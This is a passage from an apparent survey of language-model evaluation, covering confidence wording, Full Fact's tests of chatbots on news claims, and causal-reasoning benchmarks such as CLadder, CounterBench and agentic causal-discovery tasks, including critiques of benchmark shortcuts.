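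When a model writes "Wait, let me check that" in the middle of a long calculation, it may be starting a check rather than expressing doubt, and the check is useful even when the model's confidence is fairly high. These scores cover the whole reasoning text, while many users read only the final answer. They therefore don't contradict the better numerical calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval, where the models gave one probability at the end.

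The scores also depend on how the researchers convert internal signals to a scale from 0 to 1. For the token estimate, they divide by eight and cap the result at 1, and a different divisor would change the gap between confidence and wording. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they only measure whether more decisive steps are also more confident. The correlation with decisiveness was 0.445 for the token estimate, 0.210 for the one with carried-over confidence and 0.163 for sampling. The last two are weak, and the differences between the estimates make it hard to say which one the wording should match.

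Prompts that had made earlier chat models' wording more faithful barely changed these reasoning models' scores on any of the three measures, even when the prompts improved accuracy.

### Chatbots answering questions about the news

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined the kind of answers the public might receive. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many entries in its list cover more than one model, so the number of wrong answers was higher than 39.

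Some of the false answers included precise details, which can make an answer sound checked. ChatGPT wrote that a video of a fire in Glasgow "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named a street in Tel Aviv. Once the articles were online, several models corrected their answers, often citing the articles, but others repeated the mistake. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

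The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate without the number of questions asked. Full Fact also chose claims that were already misleading people, many about fake or mislabelled images, and these are harder than everyday questions. Full Fact reached the models through developer connections rather than the consumer apps. OpenAI objected to this, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image or video. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims, its website consistently debunked them. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so the results shouldn't be applied to Gemini 4.

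A more systematic project followed, and its first results came out in October. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They scored factual accuracy, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and admits its limits.

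Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. The recurring faults were often missing qualifications. Chatbots presented old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Adding "probably" would not fix these answers, because the reader needs to know where and when they apply.

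Asking a chatbot the same question every day roughly resembles the sampling test of confidence, although web results and model updates can also change the answer from one day to the next. The answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. Someone who asks only once can't see that variation and has to rely on the chatbot's wording to learn that the answer varies.

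## Written questions about cause and effect, and what high scores on them show

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT models outperformed earlier methods at answering counterfactual questions. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that the test was easy. The questions came from CRASS, a multiple-choice set that typically describes one event and asks what would have happened without it. Everyday knowledge is often enough to pick the right option.

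In *Causal Parrots*, from the same year, Zečević and colleagues argued that language models "cannot be causal" and only recite causal knowledge from their training text. They believe the models learn correlations between causal facts, such as "altitude affects temperature". A language model can link this fact to related ones without learning how altitude affects temperature. The correlations come from what they call a meta-SCM, a causal model whose variables are facts about other causal models. Language models could score highly this way, so the two sides disagreed less about which questions models could answer than about why.

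Corr2Cause, also from 2023, is a test by Zhijing Jin and colleagues that makes it much harder for models to answer from memory. A typical question describes the correlations among variables identified only by letters and asks whether a causal conclusion follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. If either A or B caused the other, or C caused both, A and B would normally be correlated. The remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C. Models at the time scored close to chance on such questions.

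### How CLadder turns a causal graph into a question

Jin and colleagues also built CLadder, a program that generates yes/no questions on all three levels of Pearl's ladder. It became one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), CLadder makes each question using a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect), a query about the graph, a causal engine that computes the answer, and a template that puts everything into English.

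In one counterfactual item, a man and a candle are in a room. Blowing out the candle makes the room dark if the candle has wax, and no other causes exist. The candle has wax. Would the room be dark if the man had not blown it out? With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule is

$$\text{dark}=\text{blown out}\ \text{AND}\ \text{wax}$$

To answer, one keeps the actual value given in the question (wax = 1), sets "blown out" to 0 and recomputes. This gives 0 AND 1 = 0, so the answer is no.

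Other questions use probabilities. A common type concerns the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE}=P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))-P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$$

Suppose the graph has one arrow, from a treatment to recovery, and 65% of treated patients recover compared with 40% of untreated ones. Because the graph has no confounder, the observed rates equal the rates under intervention. The treatment therefore increases the probability of recovery by 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25.

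GPT-4 originally scored 62% on the CLadder benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect score would leave a large part of causal reasoning untested. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that CLadder supplies all the necessary information, so a model never has to judge whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion.

### What the 2026 re-examination found

Reasoning models now regularly score above 90% on CLadder. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) investigated what those scores mean, using 9,866 new questions generated with CLadder's original program. Models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers to new questions, but they may still have learned the program's patterns from CLadder's existing questions, which have been public since 2023 and used in more than 20 other evaluations.

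Clarke and colleagues found several such patterns in the program's questions. In many questions about average treatment effects, the first two probabilities are the chances of the outcome without and with the treatment. Comparing them, and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", nearly always gives the right answer. This works even for some questions with seven probabilities.

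Collider-bias questions are even more predictable. They concern two things that don't influence each other but both affect a third, called a collider. The right answer is always "no" if the question is whether one affects the other, and "yes" if it is whether one does *not*. The program includes a correlation in the question but never uses it to determine the answer.

To test how well such patterns could predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases like "more likely" appeared, but not the causal graph. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held out from its training. Four open language models scored 52% to 64% before training on CLadder questions. All four scored above 80%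 after training on 2,000 questions and above 94% after 16,000.

Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when researchers deleted the background and the description of the causal graph. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting one unimportant word could have a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

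Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely scored high because they learned superficial patterns from CLadder data in their training text.

### Whether the models use these shortcuts

A random forest that ignores the causal graph scores 87%, so a language model's score of 90% can't establish that it reasons causally. But language models may not use the same shortcut as the random forest, and the results for individual question types suggest that the leading models often do something else.

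| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

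The bottom row covers questions like the one about the candle. The random forest scored at chance on these, so its features offered no usable shortcut. A second random forest, given a much richer numerical summary of the text, scored only 51.7%. Both reasoning models scored above 93%. The simpler explanation is that they worked through the rule, though they might have found a subtler pattern.

Collider bias shows the opposite pattern. One word in the question determines the answer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% right, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 58.6%. Models that had learned the program's regularities should have learned this one very easily. The wording may explain some of their errors. When asked whether a correlation means that one thing does *not* affect another, a model can defensibly answer "no", since a correlation doesn't establish the absence of an effect. Several weaker models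 scored exactly 50%, which is what a model would get by answering "no" every time.

Switching on reasoning also leaves the weights unchanged, so any patterns a model learned from CLadder should be available in both modes. Yet reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on deterministic counterfactuals by 24 points.

Deleting the graph may also have little effect because many of the questions can be answered without it. About a quarter of them (2,400 of 9,866) concern only overall frequencies or correlations, which don't require a graph. In other questions, the remaining numbers reveal much of the graph. If a question gives recovery rates separately for severe and mild cases, a reader can guess that severity affects recovery. If it gives just one rate with treatment and one without, a reader would naturally assume that there is no confounder. In CLadder that assumption nearly always leads to the right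 answer, so a human statistician would probably lose few points without the graph as well.

A model can also make a good guess when one probability is missing. If 90% of treated patients recover and the question omits the rate for untreated patients, that rate is probably lower. Suppose both rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one rate, $p$, and always bets on the likelier direction will be right with probability

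$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\,1-p)\,dp=0.75$$

A score of 61% to 71% after such a deletion is therefore weak evidence of a pattern specific to CLadder. With every probability removed, a model can still use everyday knowledge, such as that smoking is harmful, as a shortcut that requires no exposure to CLadder.

The sensitivity to single words is better evidence of shallow processing, but it appears to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which got 74.9% of questions of that type right. With reasoning, the same model got 99.1%.

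### What the CounterBench scores show

Clarke and colleagues also found that models with high scores on CLadder scored at chance level on CounterBench, a similar test by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025). CounterBench has 1,200 counterfactual questions that use invented words as names, so that knowledge of the world can't help. Each question involves five to nine events, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly half the questions.

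In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. A model that reasoned step by step left out the "not" before Druk when it drew the graph, and concluded that none of the later events would happen.

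| Model and setting | Accuracy on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to extract the graph and reason in steps | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to follow a worked procedure and check it | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o, one-word prompt | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one-word prompt | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one-word prompt, medium reasoning | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one-word prompt, medium reasoning | 52.1% |
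| Random forest trained on CLadder | 79.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, after training on 4,000 CLadder questions | 71.5% |
| Two experts, on a sample of 200 questions | 97.75% |

The top three rows and the experts' score come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from Clarke and colleagues. All the commercial models in the later study were from OpenAI, and the prompt asked for a one-word answer. Only two of them were also tested with reasoning, so a score no better than chance for the others reflects only how they do when they answer immediately. GPT-4o's rise from 53% to 89% shows how much immediate answers can understate a model's ability, although the prompt for the 89% score also included solved examples.

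The two reasoning models' chance-level scores on CounterBench are much harder to explain, because both models got over 93% of the same kind of question right in CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on CounterBench, and GPT-4o mini got that score on four of the five question types with a plain prompt. Counting the reasoning models' "yes" and "no" answers would help distinguish a failure of reasoning from a problem with the prompt or the marking.

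The random forest and the fine-tuned model also count against the shortcut explanation. Both had certainly learned CLadder's patterns, and both did far better than chance on CounterBench. If the frontier models got their CLadder scores from the same patterns, they should have had some of that advantage on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues accept that frontier models seem not to rely on the features the random forest used. The random forest's 79% also means CounterBench has exploitable patterns of its own.

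A more decisive test would use questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the one about the table of 200 patients, where the treatment helped even though 58% of treated patients recovered and 72% of untreated patients did. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a question generator private, or at least always reporting how well a simple model does after training on the public data.

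### When names or stories suggest an answer

The words in a question can also give away the answer. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced meaningful names in CLadder questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became $X_1$ and "cancer" became $X_2$, but kept the causal structure and the numbers the same. In five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, while accuracy on questions about associations hardly changed. The drop was 21 points for stories about vaccines, where the models have strong expectations, but accuracy rose for some neutral subjects.

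Nine larger open models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters, lost an average of 6.7 points, almost as much. All the models in the main comparison had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning shows no such dependence on names. It scored 94.1% on CLadder questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal claims contradict common sense, in tests by Clarke and colleagues.

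On CRASS, Yu and Zhou replaced every noun and found still larger drops. These drops are less informative because someone who doesn't know what $X_1$ is can't use everyday knowledge to work out what would happen without it.

Variable names also changed models' conclusions in more realistic problems. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) found this when it tested models on statistical pitfalls such as survivorship bias, which arises when the data include only the cases that lasted.

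In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle stories that contradict their expectations. In one story, a woman's stressful job causes a lack of sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and the cheerfulness sharpens her thinking. A model asked whether the job made her happier should go by the story and say yes. The researchers asked such questions directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, or had the model write out the whole causal graph and used a program to follow the arrows.

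| Type of story | Direct question | Reasoning first | Answer from the model's own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, fits expectations | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflicts with them | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, fits expectations | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflicts with them | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The models could extract the right structure from the text but didn't use it when they answered. Accuracy also fell when a story mentioned effects before their causes, and using the extracted graph again largely avoided the problem. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the model both its graph and the story.

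The design may exaggerate the conflict because the graph method counts any chain of arrows as a cause. Someone can accept every link in a story and still hesitate to say that streambank erosion causes higher prices. The models tested are also old by now. The strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models still have trouble with similar texts. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. One medical passage describes a blocked artery that went untreated for four hours. The questions ask what caused the patient's symptoms, what a procedure to open the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. GPT-5 scored 93.0% on causes stated in the text, 82.2% on interventions and 72.1% on counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were within about a point of these.

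Each passage comes with all three questions, so differences between passages can't explain the decline, but differences in how the researchers made the questions might. Answers to the questions about stated causes come from earlier datasets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers for interventions and counterfactuals. Human reviewers checked them, but there is often more room to disagree about what would have happened than about what cause the text gives. The researchers also kept only causes and effects that several models, including GPT-5, rated as unrelated when shown them without the passage. This removes questions that a model could answer from memory and makes the test harder than ordinary reading.

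### Open-ended what-if questions

Multiple-choice and yes/no questions don't test whether a model can work out a long chain of consequences for itself. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have many plausible answers, so the benchmark scores the model's explanation instead of comparing it with one correct outcome.

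The judge, GPT-5.4, splits each response into claims, identifies the causal links between them and checks whether the response supports each link. The share of supported links is the process score. The judge also rates the response from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and sticks to the premise. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 100.

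| Model | Process | Criteria | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

The process score measures whether a response states and supports its own causal links, so a false claim can pass if it is well explained. GPT-5.5's final score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that it got about 65% of the questions right. A judge from its own developer also scored its answers and may have favoured their style. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 2.5 points in the process score. Most of its lead came from the ratings on the criteria, where a judge has more discretion. All six models had higher process scores on science and technology (72.8 for GPT-5.5) than on history and society (57.4).

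### How models and people reason about two causes of one effect

Some causal judgments have no single correct number but still follow rules. If a lawn is wet, rain or a sprinkler could be responsible. Learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet lawn. Psychologists call this explaining away. If nobody has looked at the lawn, and rain and sprinkler use are independent, learning that the sprinkler was on should not change the estimate for rain.

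Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 tasks of this type. The stories concerned weather, the economy and society, and gave no probabilities. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the causes and $E$ for the effect, they measured explaining away as

$$\text{EA}=P(C_1 \mid E,\ \text{no } C_2)-P(C_1 \mid E,\ C_2)$$

People explained away only weakly, scoring about 0.1, and they also let one cause affect their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect. Most models explained away much more strongly and treated the causes as independent.

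That doesn't automatically make the models better reasoners. How much explaining away is correct depends on how reliably each cause works and how often the effect occurs for other reasons. Dettki and colleagues describe this with a formula in which $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes that are present, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect:

$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2)=1-(1-b)(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

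The calculation omits the factor for any absent cause. The table gives the correct amount of explaining away under three illustrative assumptions, with each cause present half the time.

| Strength of each cause | Chance of other causes | $P(C_1)$ without $C_2$ | $P(C_1)$ with $C_2$ | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

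Someone who assumes that the stated causes are weak and that there are many unmentioned ones should therefore score about as low as the students did. The fitted formulas suggest that people made these assumptions, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the assumptions in the top row. Those assumptions are sensible in a puzzle, but in a hospital or a business, other causes nearly always exist. The formula doesn't justify the students' other error, since the stories described the causes as independent.

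Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave nearly the same pattern of answers when the researchers replaced the names with random strings or added irrelevant sentences. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less stable, though written reasoning helped it considerably. Dettki and colleagues had no human results for those altered versions, so they can't say whether people's answers would have been as stable.

Older models did worse. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared four models and found that GPT-4o explained away most strongly, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't do so at all. Later that year, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) found explaining away in 27 of 30 models.

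### What model size changes

Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so comparisons within one family are more informative about the effect of size. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on statements about events, then tested which causal relations the models inferred. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters made the models better at inferring from counterfactual statements that one event did not cause another, but not at inferring that one event did cause another, where even the largest model was no better than chance.

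Model size may matter more for connecting different forms of the same information. For example, a description can state that 20% of long-term smokers develop lung cancer, or survey records can show the disease in one smoker in five. In *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, Englberger and Dhami (2026) fine-tuned models on records or descriptions and tested whether their answers to explicit questions about the statistics changed. They also put both forms into a single prompt. Larger models seemed to store the two forms in a partly shared way, while smaller ones were less able to combine them.

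This ability is useful for causal reasoning, but a model could have it and still confuse observation with intervention.

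## Tasks in which a model must plan experiments or analyse data to find causes

A written question gives the model its evidence, and often the causal graph as well. Researchers usually start with neither, and have to choose what to measure, what to change and when to stop. Several benchmarks from 2026 test language models in this situation by having them act as agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

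Recall helps little in most of these tests, because a program builds a new, hidden causal model for each task, so no training text contains the answer. The variables may have random strings for names, or realistic names whose roles the program assigns at random. Shortcuts in the wording, like those in CLadder, are also harder to find when the evidence is a table of noisy numbers that the language model requested. Where the language model can run experiments, each one uses part of a budget, so it can't try everything.

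### Direct causes and ancestors

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 6,727 episodes of a simulated A/B test, the kind of trial in which a company shows two versions of a website to randomly chosen visitors. The model gets a list of variables with meaningless names, an outcome $Y$ and a budget, and must name the direct causes of $Y$ and estimate the effect of each.

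The agent has two main actions. "Observe" buys rows of data from the system as it normally runs. "Experiment" costs more per row and lets the agent set one or more variables to chosen values in one group and to other values in a second group, with the simulator assigning rows to the groups at random. In 3,802 episodes, every effect is linear. In the other 2,925, effects on the outcome can be curved, and the agent has to estimate the curve.

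Experiments alone don't solve the task, because a variable can affect $Y$ without being a direct cause. Take a chain in which $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects $Y$:

$$B=2A+\text{noise},\qquad Y=3B+\text{noise}$$

| Experiment | Average change in $Y$ |
|---|---|
| Raise $A$ from 0 to 1 and leave $B$ alone | +6 |
| Raise $A$ from 0 to 1 and hold $B$ at 0 | 0 |
| Raise $B$ from 0 to 1 and hold $A$ at 0 | +3 |

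The top row is a properly randomised experiment in which $A$ raises $Y$, but only through $B$. $A$ is therefore an ancestor of $Y$, not a direct cause (a parent), and an agent that lists $A$ with an effect of 6 gets the task wrong. The same experiment can also miss a direct cause. If $A$ also lowered $Y$ by 6 directly, the two effects would cancel ($2\times3-6=0$) and the agent would see no change. Liu and colleagues therefore count an experiment as controlled only if it holds all the other candidate causes fixed.

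For someone who only wants to raise $Y$, the right number is 6. The direct effect matters when the mechanism might change, for example because someone else is about to fix $B$.

### How much of the failure is experimental design

Among the errors they could attribute, Liu and colleagues trace 94.4% in linear tasks and 84.5% in nonlinear tasks to experimental design. A program checks the agent's experiments on each variable and assigns each error to the first step that went wrong. The agent may never have tested the variable, may have tested it without holding the others fixed, or may have used too few rows. An error counts as a failure to resolve or interpret the evidence only if the agent made none of these mistakes.

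A smaller study supports this reading. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data on 15 systems, including one experiment for each candidate cause. When those experiments held the other candidates fixed, the model found exactly the right causes in 14 systems. When the experiments let the other candidates vary, it did so in 9. If the results differed on only five systems, all five would favour the same kind of experiment by chance about 6% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not firm. In a separate test, the researchers showed the same model the true graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, and it ran no controlled experiment on any of 15 systems.

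The 94.4% depends heavily on a choice in how it was calculated, though, because the program ignores observational data. In the chain above, an agent with enough observational rows can fit $Y$ to $A$ and $B$ together and get about 0 for $A$ and 3 for $B$ without an experiment. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on the rows the agents had obtained, and credited the agents with whatever it found.

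| Where the error arose, linear tasks | Experiments only | Observational rows also count |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | 94.0% | 31.3% |
| Evidence in hand, no right answer drawn from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Still unresolved when the agent submitted | 3.6% | 3.6% |

(The left-hand figure is 94.0% because some episodes had no stored rows.) In 80% of these episodes, the agent already had enough data. The researchers treat the right-hand column as an upper bound, since the agents never ran the analysis. Even so, it changes what the headline number means, because most errors came from never making a comparison that holds the other causes fixed, either by experiment or by calculation. The drop from 14 to 9 also fits this account, since reading a controlled experiment takes little more than comparing two averages, while uncontrolled data need an adjustment that Sonnet 4.6 often failed to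 make.

The errors also come mostly from one model, Sonnet 4.6, which produced 2,876 of the 3,091 attributed errors in the four models that had enough errors to analyse separately.

Standard statistical methods can easily solve these tasks. A script that adjusts for the other variables, using only observational rows, identified the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six language models together did so in 16 of 48 episodes on the same five systems, with at least five times the script's budget.

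### What more money, better tools and instructions change

Raising the budget 125-fold increased the share of linear tasks in which the agents identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. The agents used most of the extra budget to test more variables. They ran no controlled experiments below the top budget, and at the top budget they ran one in only 15% of episodes. The share of errors caused by never testing a variable fell from 90% to 0%, while the share caused by uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors remained at the top budget.

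With four basic statistical tools, the agent did better at the lowest budget than it did without them at a budget 125 times larger. The tools helped it extract answers from observational rows, which used little of the budget. This is consistent with much of the problem lying in analysis. Tools for checking a proposed causal structure made no difference, because the agents seldom had a conclusion to check. Limiting how much data the agent could get in one request also raised success from 21% to 64%, by preventing it from choosing unsuitable sample sizes.

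The researchers also tried putting a five-step procedure into the prompt. In its version for nonlinear tasks, the agent should:

1. take an observational sample;
2. test each candidate while holding every other one fixed;
3. try at least four values of each surviving cause, to find the shape of its effect;
4. spend the remaining budget where it reduces uncertainty most;
5. stop once the causes and the shapes are settled.

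The table gives medians for nonlinear tasks. The error is the average distance between the estimated and true effect curves, scaled so that, for a straight line, it equals the error in the slope.

| Model | Controlled experiments | Error | Experiments with the procedure | Error with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 0.051 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 0.055 | – | – |
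| Qwen3.8 Max | 10 | 0.070 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0.074 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0.083 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.090 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 0.105 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 0.120 | – | – |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1 | 0.598 | 7 | 0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.503 | 9 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0 | 0.445 | 8 | 0.365 |

Sonnet 4.6 could already run controlled experiments, since it did so when prompted, but it didn't run them unprompted, even when it could reason at length first. Sonnet 5 runs them without being told to. This suggests that training caused the difference, though the two models may also differ in size.

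Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt can make a model run controlled experiments but cannot give it the underlying capability. In linear tasks, three weaker models prompted to follow this procedure scored 87%, 73% and 40%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without the prompt. But two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60% and 53%, below two of the three prompted models. The conclusion therefore holds when the prompted models are compared with GPT-6 Astra, but not in general.

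A model's price tier poorly predicts its results. On harder linear tasks, the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right causes 91% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found them 36% of the time. However, each model worked on its own set of only 11 systems. On nonlinear tasks, the Pro model's error was about half Flash's.

### Finding out what to test

The prompt in *Causal Discovery Bench* specifies exactly what the agent is looking for. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks in which the agent has to work out what to test with tasks in which the question specifies it.

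In the repair tasks, a production system has started to perform badly. The agent has 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, far from the best setting of 25.6, and this leads to a nutrient problem that no instrument measures directly. Canopy temperature correlates with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. The simulator scores a fix by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

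$$\text{benefit}=\frac{\text{result with the agent's fix}-\text{result with no fix}}{\text{result with the best fix}-\text{result with no fix}}$$

Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week. The pass mark is 0.9, so a fix that reached 970 would score $280/350=0.8$ and fail. The agent must also explain the mechanism well enough for its answer to be accepted.

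GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Because the simulator can score every setting an agent tries, the researchers could see where each investigation stopped. These are percentages of 54 systems, from each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a real cause on its own | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
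|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra nearly always found a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix also needed. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. The hardest systems were those with two independent causes and those in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. No model fixed more than 6% of either kind.

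In the question tasks, the agent can still request data and run experiments, but the question names the comparison or decision. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, while GPT-6 Astra got 41% with the same agent design and 77% with its best design. Some of this reversal comes from the interface. A program translates the agent's requests into commands, and it accepted 93.8% of requests from Claude models but 79.4% from the others, with each rejection using up one of only four turns. GPT-6 Astra's 41% is no better than the 45% it got by guessing without data on a larger set of questions, which also suggests that something other than causal reasoning was holding it back. The interface can't explain Gemini's results, since Gemini did well on the questions without Claude's higher acceptance rate but almost never repaired a system.

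Even the repair scores mix several abilities. The agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, so the standard score partly measures note-taking. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 30%. Single comparisons are noisy, though. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three identical runs.

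A simple script is again a strong baseline. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then tunes the dose. The script fixed about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, although the script couldn't explain the mechanism well. It uses correlation only to choose what to test, and the experiments then rule out the misleading candidates.

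### Analysing the same data

In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), agents cannot run experiments. Every agent gets the same story, data table and question, and can write code to analyse the data. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the agent should abstain on those.

One story concerns a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the permeability of the subsoil is an unrecorded confounder, so the data don't determine the average effect of irrigation without further assumptions. Agents recovered the causal graph perfectly from such stories in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam, a set of 100 tasks whose mix follows real causal studies. Judging whether the graph permits an answer was much harder. On questions that tested whether to abstain, GPT-6 Astra decided correctly 96% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 52% and GLM 5.3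 46%.

Some of these errors are more defensible than they look. The subsidy affects erosion only by changing irrigation, so statisticians would call it an instrument. If irrigation had the same effect on every field, the subsidy would be enough to estimate that effect. A model that gives a number may be making this common assumption without stating it, and Leban and colleagues found that instruments often led models to give an answer.

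On the composite score, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam with 0.211, ahead of GLM 5.3 with 0.268. On a harder exam of 200 tasks, most of them with very noisy measurements, GLM 5.3 came first with 0.559, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 0.627 and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 0.733. GPT-6 Astra still had the highest pass rate there on questions with a discrete answer, 90.4%. It lost its lead on 95% intervals, which the exam scores as

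$$\text{interval score}=\text{width}+40\times\text{distance by which the interval misses the truth}$$

before scaling. Suppose the true effect is 2.0. An interval from 2.1 to 2.3 scores $0.2+40\times0.1=4.2$, while a much vaguer one from 1.5 to 2.9 scores only 1.4. Every model's intervals contained the truth less often than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval around it was too narrow. This is overconfidence of the kind that calibration tests measure, in a form that matters directly to anyone using the estimate.

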